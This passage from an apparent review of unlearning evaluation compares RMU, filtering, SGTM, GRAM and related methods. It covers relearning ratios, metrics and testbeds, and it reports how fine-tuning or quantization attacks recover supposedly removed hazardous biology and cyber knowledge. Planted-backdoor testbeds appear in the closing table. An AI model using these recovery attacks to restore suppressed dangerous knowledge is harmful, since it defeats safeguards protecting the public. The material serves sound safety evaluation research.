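| Model | Steps to regain the original loss | Biology tokens |
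|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model needed only about a seventh as much training as a model that had never read the biology articles, so RMU had left most of what the model needed in place. SGTM's result is harder to judge because the method also made the model slightly worse at everything else, and a worse model may learn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when they were as poor at general text as the SGTM model. In the later stages, the SGTM model relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model, so SGTM had probably removed about as much as the weak filter, rather than as much as the strict one.

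SGTM may have an advantage when the labels are incomplete. In another experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but after the deletion the model retained only as much from them as it would have learned from about 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. Once the labelled text had trained certain weights on Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the same weights.

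*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the module removes the model's knowledge of the subject, and keeping it preserves that knowledge for users the developer trusts. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models.

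They report a *compute ratio*, the fraction of the ordinary model's training at which it predicted a given kind of text as well as the new model does. A ratio of 0.5 means that the new model matches the ordinary one halfway through training. The table gives results for a small model trained on children's stories, where the targets are certain topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set.

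| Method | Topics to keep | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models reached a ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never been trained on, since a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. An unlearned model with a ratio of 0, which Roland and colleagues describe as ideal for a removed subject, would be far worse at predicting such stories than a model that had never been trained on one. The last column is the best evidence against MaxEnt, because the same fine-tuning brought the MaxEnt model almost to the level of the original and left the filtered models well short.

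They found similar results in a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. When they removed the labels from half the training data in a smaller model, GRAM did better than filtering, with ratios of 0.60 and 0.85 respectively on the removed subjects. The filtered model had learned those subjects from the unlabelled half, so it would be a poor reference model.

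The gap between GRAM and the ordinary model on virology widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and so did the gap for filtering. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues point out that the gap is relative. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. They also recovered less after fine-tuning, partly because the attack stayed the same size. It used 0.5 million tokens per subject, equal to about a fifth of the virology text in the smallest model's training set but only 0.2% of that in the largest model's. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

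All the GRAM results measure prediction loss. Roland and colleagues defend loss as a strong predictor of performance on real tasks, but accept that it may give an incomplete picture. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary words. When they looked at individual tokens, the damage from deleting a module was concentrated on a few specialised terms, as one would hope, but this doesn't show whether the model could answer a virologist's question.

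### Reading a relearning curve

A *relearning curve* plots a model's performance on the target against the amount of further training on it. With a filtered model for comparison, it can be reduced to a ratio:

$$r = \frac{T_{\text{unlearned}}}{T_{\text{filtered}}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs to reach the original model's loss on the target. If $r$ is well below 1, the unlearned model has a head start that a model without the knowledge wouldn't have. If $r$ is 1, the result is what removal would produce.

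A still higher ratio does not mean better removal. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on text with the most medical documents filtered out, and took a step of gradient ascent on some of those documents after every 50 ordinary steps. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to reach the unfiltered model's loss, while the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million.

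| Study | Comparison with a filtered model | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | RMU, strict filter | 0.14 |
| Rathi and Radford | RMU, token filter | 0.08 |
| Rathi and Radford | RMU, document filter | 0.67 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | RMU on top of filtering | 1.5 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Gradient ascent during pretraining, on top of filtering | 20 |

A model can't have less medical knowledge than none, so a ratio of 20 must mean that gradient ascent made medicine harder to learn. This resistance is useful to a developer who wants to release a model's weights. It also complicates tests for removal, because a method could leave some knowledge in place, add some resistance, and produce a ratio near 1 by accident.

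How quickly the loss falls during fine-tuning helps to tell these cases apart. A sudden drop suggests that training has removed a disruption, while a gradual one looks more like learning. Before any fine-tuning, Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Compared with the unfiltered model, the loss was 1.27 higher after filtering alone, 4.09 higher after filtering and gradient ascent, and 4.69 higher after filtering and RMU. RMU worked best by that measure, but once fine-tuning began, the RMU model's loss on medical text fell steeply and soon approached that of the model that had only been filtered. The loss of the model with gradient ascent declined gradually.

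The token counts from one study don't apply to another. Filtered models needed about 0.1 million tokens of fine-tuning in *DETER* and 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, and in *Deep Ignorance* they still resisted fine-tuning after 300 million. One likely reason is that the unfiltered model in *DETER* had learned medicine from educational web pages, while the fine-tuning and the test used medical papers. A little training on the style of such papers may have been enough for the filtered model to match its loss without much medical knowledge. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by including ordinary scientific papers in the general training text. *Deep Ignorance* also tested answers to questions, a different standard from predicting text.

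### Hazardous text and harmless substitutes

Most of these experiments removed harmless knowledge. Shilov and colleagues used general biology and Spanish, partly because their models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP. The two medical studies also used a substitute for dangerous knowledge. GRAM's virology and cybersecurity papers come from real dual-use fields, but they are published research, and Lisp isn't dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest to removing dangerous knowledge, though it uses the same proxy questions as other work on WMDP.

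One exception is *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, which removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline. That appears to mean the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, which is useful but leaves it far from ignorant of the subject.

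The finding that unlearned models relearn faster than filtered ones probably doesn't depend on how dangerous the material is, since it appears with medicine, general biology, children's stories and the WMDP papers. Estimates of how much useful knowledge is lost to filtering are less likely to carry over to hazardous text. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, and Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of theirs, but hazardous text is probably much rarer. The substitutes may therefore exaggerate the loss. They may also make filtering look too easy, because an article about biology is easier to recognise than a dangerous detail in an otherwise harmless article.

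Filtering may also work only when the target is knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that another project's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

### What filtering takes with it

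A filter can remove useful material along with the hazardous. Shilov and colleagues report that only 44% of what the *Deep Ignorance* filter flagged was about the target when the filter was set to catch 98% of such text. O'Brien and colleagues say that they deliberately filtered too much, and that better classifiers are an achievable engineering goal. They also found no apparent harm to general abilities, including school and college biology. However, they left virology and medical genetics out of that check because these overlap with the target, so it didn't cover the subjects where harm was most likely.

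The medical studies did find some harm to related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering raised the loss on the correct answers to biology questions by 0.44, about a third of the rise for medicine, and barely affected other subjects. To limit this harm, Rathi and Radford filtered tokens instead of documents, which damaged biology less for the same effect on medicine. They still call filtering "a blunt instrument". SGTM, an alternative to filtering, preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strict filter did, and before any fine-tuning its loss on biology text was higher than with either filter.

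Researchers can subtract this harm when they judge an unlearning method. The rise of 0.44 estimates how much biology a model loses because it was not trained on medicine. Adding RMU brought the rise to 1.13, so about 0.69 came from RMU.

GRAM avoids part of the problem by keeping the knowledge available to approved users, but everyone else still loses whatever the module holds. Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges the same limit for filtering and GRAM.

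Building a reference model also depends on identifying the training examples to leave out. For facts about a particular virus, researchers can at least try to find the documents that contain them. But the ability to find mistakes in a computer program comes from all kinds of code and technical writing. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities from their definition because there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

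## Which choices make a test's conclusions carry over?

Few researchers can pretrain a model without the target, so most have to use an imperfect testbed. How far their results apply elsewhere depends on the dataset, the training settings, the attack and the score. Changing any one of these can change which method looks best.

### Three requirements that conflict

Deeb and Roger list three properties that the facts in a retraining test should ideally have. The facts should be independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help a model infer the rest. They should already be in the model rather than added by fine-tuning, because fine-tuned facts may respond differently to unlearning. The test facts should also resemble what people want to remove in practice.

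None of their four datasets fully meets all three requirements. The birth years are independent, but the researchers have to teach them to the model first and nobody needs to remove them. The dates in Years are independent and the model already knows them, but they are harmless. WMDP is closest to real use, but many of its questions overlap. For example, two ask what the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee is for.

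Making WMDP's questions more independent of one another also made the test less realistic. Deeb and Roger used an automatic measure of similarity to find overlapping questions, and set it so strictly that most of the questions it excluded didn't really overlap. They also removed questions that test a skill, such as working out which input makes a piece of code return a certain value. Practice on one such question helps with the next, so they are hard to split into independent groups. But a developer worried about cyberattacks may care more about this skill than about knowledge of particular programs. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't cover unlearning abilities such as coding.

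A smaller dataset also gives a less precise estimate of accuracy. If each question is held out once, accuracy on the 785 questions that remain in the smaller dataset has a margin of error of up to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for all 3,260 questions.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) instead makes the connections between facts part of the test. Suppose a model should forget that someone was born in Lyon. It can still infer the birthplace if it retains which hospital the person was born in and that the hospital is in Lyon. The paper approximates the model's confidence in such a chain of facts by its confidence in the least certain one. If the model's confidence is 90% for the hospital and 80% for its location, the chain gets 80%. Lowering the confidence for the hospital to 20% lowers the chain to 20%. To check for damage to other knowledge, the paper samples 30 nearby facts for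 each target, leaving out any that help to reconstruct it.

Connected facts are closer to how real knowledge works, but they rule out a clean retraining test, because training the model on the hospital where a person was born would help it infer the birthplace. Researchers therefore need independent facts to test whether a fact is still in the weights, and connected facts to test whether a model could infer it.

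### Unseen examples and fair tuning

Many tests check forgetting on the same examples the method used for unlearning. According to Chew and colleagues, none of eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle images and text fully separates unlearning examples from test examples. Their own benchmark, GEMMU, gives the method five images of each subject and tests the model on ten others, with reworded questions.

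In the case Chew and colleagues show in detail, the model seemed to have forgotten more of the forget set and kept more of the retain set when it was tested on familiar examples than on unseen ones. The gap was much larger for questions with images than for questions in text alone. They point out that photographs of Tokyo Tower can differ in angle, background and style, so a model may learn to fail on a few particular photographs without forgetting the tower.

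These unseen examples still cover the same facts, whereas WMDP's questions may cover facts missing from the papers used for unlearning. Researchers may call both designs, and retraining tests, "held-out" evaluation, but only a retraining test is designed to show whether the facts are still in the weights.

The form of the unlearning text can also affect which method looks best. When Deeb and Roger used text that was related to the WMDP questions but didn't necessarily contain the tested facts, RMU did better than gradient difference. Gradient difference worked best when the unlearning used the same multiple-choice format as the test and penalised only the answer. That result is a poor guide to practical use, since nobody has a multiple-choice question for everything a model should forget.

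Training settings matter just as much. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL minimisation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same learning rate for both. At a rate of 0.00001, RMU performed clearly better, and KL minimisation seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL minimisation performed much better.

They therefore searched for the best settings for each method separately, using only the training examples. Their published results on unseen examples give an overall score, the average performance on the retain set minus the average on the forget set. For LLaVA, the score is 34 points for KL minimisation and 18 for RMU. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, it is less than 1 for KL minimisation and 31 for RMU.

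So the ranking still depended on the model after tuning, but the tuning may have been incomplete. For KL minimisation on Qwen, the search selected a learning rate of 0.00002, the highest it tried. On LLaVA, the best rate was 0.00005, which the researchers didn't try on Qwen. KL minimisation might have done much better on Qwen with a higher rate. When a search selects the highest or lowest value it tried, researchers should extend the range before concluding that a method doesn't work.

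RMU's score of 31 also obscures a large difference between image and text questions. After unlearning, Qwen answered 2% of multiple-choice questions correctly when a picture showed the subject, but 84% when the text named it. RMU had broken the link between the picture and the knowledge but left the knowledge almost intact. A test with only image questions would have counted this as nearly perfect forgetting.

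### Which attack should the model withstand?

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared 12 methods for removing hazardous biology, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It then repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on WMDP, where a lower figure means less hazardous knowledge in its answers.

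| When they tested the model | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| After further training on the forget set | 69% | 79% |
| After training on school maths problems | 60% | 32% |
| After training on pairs of sentences | 70% | 35% |
| After training on film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| After quantization | 36% | 29% |

NPO held up somewhat better against training on the forget set, while RMU held up much better against training on unrelated material. On these figures, a developer who lets customers fine-tune a model on their own harmless data would prefer RMU, but neither method offers much protection against someone who has the biology papers. Both methods withstood quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

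The mildest attacks give the best evidence that knowledge survived. Film reviews and sentence pairs can't teach a model biology, so when training on sentence pairs raised the NPO model's accuracy from 36% to 70%, the model must still have had much of the knowledge. The 69% after training on the forget set is harder to interpret because the papers may have retaught the model some of the answers. Retraining on independent facts avoids this problem while still using material close to the target.

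The two methods also did different amounts of damage. The models' MMLU scores were similar, at 72% for NPO and 76% for RMU, but when they had to write out their answers to maths problems, the NPO model solved none and the RMU model solved 90%. A comparison of robustness should account for this damage, since a method can make an attack harder by breaking the model.

The result of an attack on one testbed may not carry over to another either. On the books in MUSE, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised the NPO model's score on the removed material from 2 to 30 out of 100. On WMDP, which tests knowledge from pretraining, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 28% after quantization. Passing the test on WMDP therefore doesn't guarantee passing it on MUSE. This doesn't show that pretrained knowledge is safer from quantization, because the two benchmarks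 also differ in their questions and scoring.

Researchers also have to decide how hard to try to recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger retrained each model at six learning rates and used the best result. They searched a much wider range of training settings when they tested RepNoise, a method meant to make a model resist this kind of training. Some settings raised accuracy to the level the original model reached with the same training. An attacker who tried only one setting might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

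Fine-tuning can weaken a model's abilities before unlearning starts. Fan and colleagues found that teaching models the material in TOFU or in MUSE's news articles made them substantially worse at following instructions. Researchers who compare an unlearned model only with the fine-tuned one will miss this damage, so it makes sense to report the model's abilities before fine-tuning too.

### Testing the metrics

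A test's result depends on how researchers score it, even with a good dataset and a strong attack. *OpenUnlearning* compared 12 metrics by applying them to models whose knowledge of the authors in TOFU was already established.

To test whether a metric detects knowledge, the researchers trained 60 models. Half learned the facts about 20 authors from the original questions, other wordings or biographies. The other half learned from similar material without those facts. Each metric received a *faithfulness* score, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above one without it. A metric no better than chance would score 0.5.

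The researchers also took about 400 unlearned models and selected those that still worked well and that the metric judged to have forgotten the facts. They then trained these models on the forget set again and compared the gain in each model's score with the gain in a reference model that had never learned the facts:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the reference model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\ 1\right)$$

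If the reference model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.5, $R$ is 0.4. The unlearned model has recovered faster than the reference model, which starts without the knowledge, so the metric probably missed knowledge that was still there. A similar check measured whether quantization made forgotten knowledge reappear.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Retraining | Quantization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
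| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

*Extraction strength*, the best metric overall, measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can finish the rest word for word. If it needs the first 4 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.8. The truth ratio was slightly better at telling models with and without the knowledge apart, but much worse in the retraining check. (The version tested here differs a little from the one in the original TOFU paper, and the comparison didn't include forget quality.)

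All of this evidence comes from invented facts in a model with one billion parameters. *OpenUnlearning* did not validate the metrics on real pretrained knowledge, and it says that the work needs to cover more types of unlearning. It also warns that a metric may not transfer from one benchmark to another. Word overlap suits the short answers in MUSE, for example, but TOFU's answers are longer, and a model can score points for repeating the template around the fact. Extraction strength could instead underestimate hazardous knowledge, because a model may know a fact about a virus without being able to complete any particular sentence about it.

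*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the recommended metrics for TOFU and each benchmark's own metrics elsewhere. This is reasonable, but the evidence for the TOFU metrics doesn't support the results on the other benchmarks. To validate metrics for real knowledge, researchers would need pairs of models, one with the knowledge and one without. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released could provide such pairs for biology.

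A method's ranking can also depend on which metrics researchers combine. When *OpenUnlearning* ranked eight unlearning methods by forgetting, utility and privacy together, SimNPO came first and gradient difference last. When it left out privacy, gradient difference came first and SimNPO sixth. The privacy score measures how closely an unlearned model resembles the reference model when someone tests whether it was trained on particular examples. Gradient difference suppressed the facts so strongly that its model no longer resembled one that had never seen them.

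The ranking without privacy rewards this excess. The reference model scored 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for utility, which gives about 0.47 under the same formula. It would rank below six of the eight methods, although they are supposed to imitate it. The privacy score requires a reference model, which most real targets don't have, so researchers can usually calculate only the ranking without privacy.

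### Harmless real facts as a middle course

Harmless facts from pretraining, such as the dates in the Years dataset, meet two of the three requirements and avoid the risks of hazardous material. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining restored these facts about as readily as it restored the WMDP answers. Results on a useful substitute should also predict whether an improvement to a method will work on hazardous knowledge.

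Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, provide a good test of this because they tried the same improvement on Years and on both parts of WMDP. They started from the observation that a model's internal representations vary a lot along a few directions and only a little along all the others. Existing methods mostly change the few dominant directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ is roughly

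$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount of variation along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant direction. Retraining then reverses about 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, it reverses only about 3%.

Their method, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts more on the remaining directions. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which disrupts the output of one component in each layer. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters common directions out of the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on held-out facts after retraining, without and with MCU.

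| Base method | Years | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.3% → 54.9% | 54.6% → 53.9% | 49.8% → 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 51.5% → 49.5% | 55.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 57.5% |
| RMU with CIR | 37.4% → 33.7% | 50.5% → 43.3% | 47.6% → 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 39.4% → 30.9% | 37.2% → 31.6% | 29.7% → 26.4% |

MCU lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, so the results on Years correctly indicated that it would help on WMDP, but they were a poor guide to how much. With RMU alone, MCU lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on Years but only about 1 point on either part of WMDP. With RMU and CIR, it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on Years and 7 to 8 on WMDP. The largest drop on Years may be partly due to extra damage to the model, because MCU also lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 52.0% in that run. The main results have no margins of error, so the drops of one or two points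 could be due to chance.

Years was also unreliable for choosing between methods. MLP Breaking beat RMU by about 13 points on Years but lost to it by 9 on biology. The large differences did carry over. CIR helped a lot on most of the tests, and the combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU had the lowest accuracy on all three datasets. Researchers can reasonably use harmless facts to screen out weak methods, but they need to test on hazardous knowledge to estimate the size of an improvement or to choose between methods that perform similarly.

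Xiao and colleagues also report how much accuracy rises during retraining, but this can be misleading because the rise depends on the starting accuracy. For MLP Breaking with CIR on cybersecurity, MCU reduced the rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that reduction came from the model starting at 25.9% instead of 20.2%, so accuracy after retraining is a better measure.

The best results in the table, between 26% and 32%, are close to the 25% expected from guessing. By this test, methods have improved greatly since Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on real facts. But Xiao and colleagues argue that the minor directions hold details specific to each example, which is why retraining on some facts doesn't restore others. MCU may therefore be hiding each fact separately instead of removing it. Retraining on other facts would fail to restore it in either case,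 so a different kind of attack is needed to tell which happened.

### What each testbed can support

| Testbed | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | A method fails even with a complete forget set; its outputs do or don't match those of a reference model | The method removes pretrained knowledge |
| Secret words | One tool finds hidden information more reliably than another | A tool would find secrets equally often in a model that nobody trained to keep them |
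| Planted backdoors | Training can miss behaviour that its prompts never trigger | A method that includes the trigger would fail too |
| Harmless real facts | Pretrained facts survive unlearning; a change to a method probably helps | The change will help equally on hazardous knowledge; the method removes skills |
| WMDP | A method suppresses answers close to a real hazard; recovered answers were still in the model | A low score means removal; the model can't help with an attack |
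| Filtered-pretraining pairs | An unlearned model relearns faster or slower than one that lacked the knowledge | The method removes abilities that have no identifiable training examples |

Suppose a new method gets a forget quality of 0.9 on TOFU after unlearning 20 authors, and keeps nearly all of the model's utility. Its developers can conclude that the model's truth ratios on the 400 questions about those authors closely resemble those of a model that was never trained on them, but not yet that the weights no longer contain the facts or that the method would work on virology.

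They can easily check the first possibility within TOFU. Following Yoon, Hong and colleagues, they would train the unlearned model and the reference model on full-name questions about other authors. If only the unlearned model starts producing the forgotten names, the method has suppressed them, and there is little point in testing it on hazardous knowledge.

If neither model produces the names, the developers should next test retraining on the dates in Years. These facts come from pretraining, but they are still independent and harmless. The developers should run the same test on RMU, which leaves such dates recoverable, to confirm that their attack works.

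If retraining brings accuracy on the held-out dates back to 60% for both methods, the success on TOFU didn't carry over to pretrained facts. If accuracy recovers for RMU but stays near 30% for the new method, the developers have good reason to continue to WMDP. There they should add an attack that doesn't rely on one fact helping to recover another, and ask harmless biology questions that avoid the target's vocabulary. They should also retrain a filtered model in the same way, to measure how much of any gain comes from new learning.
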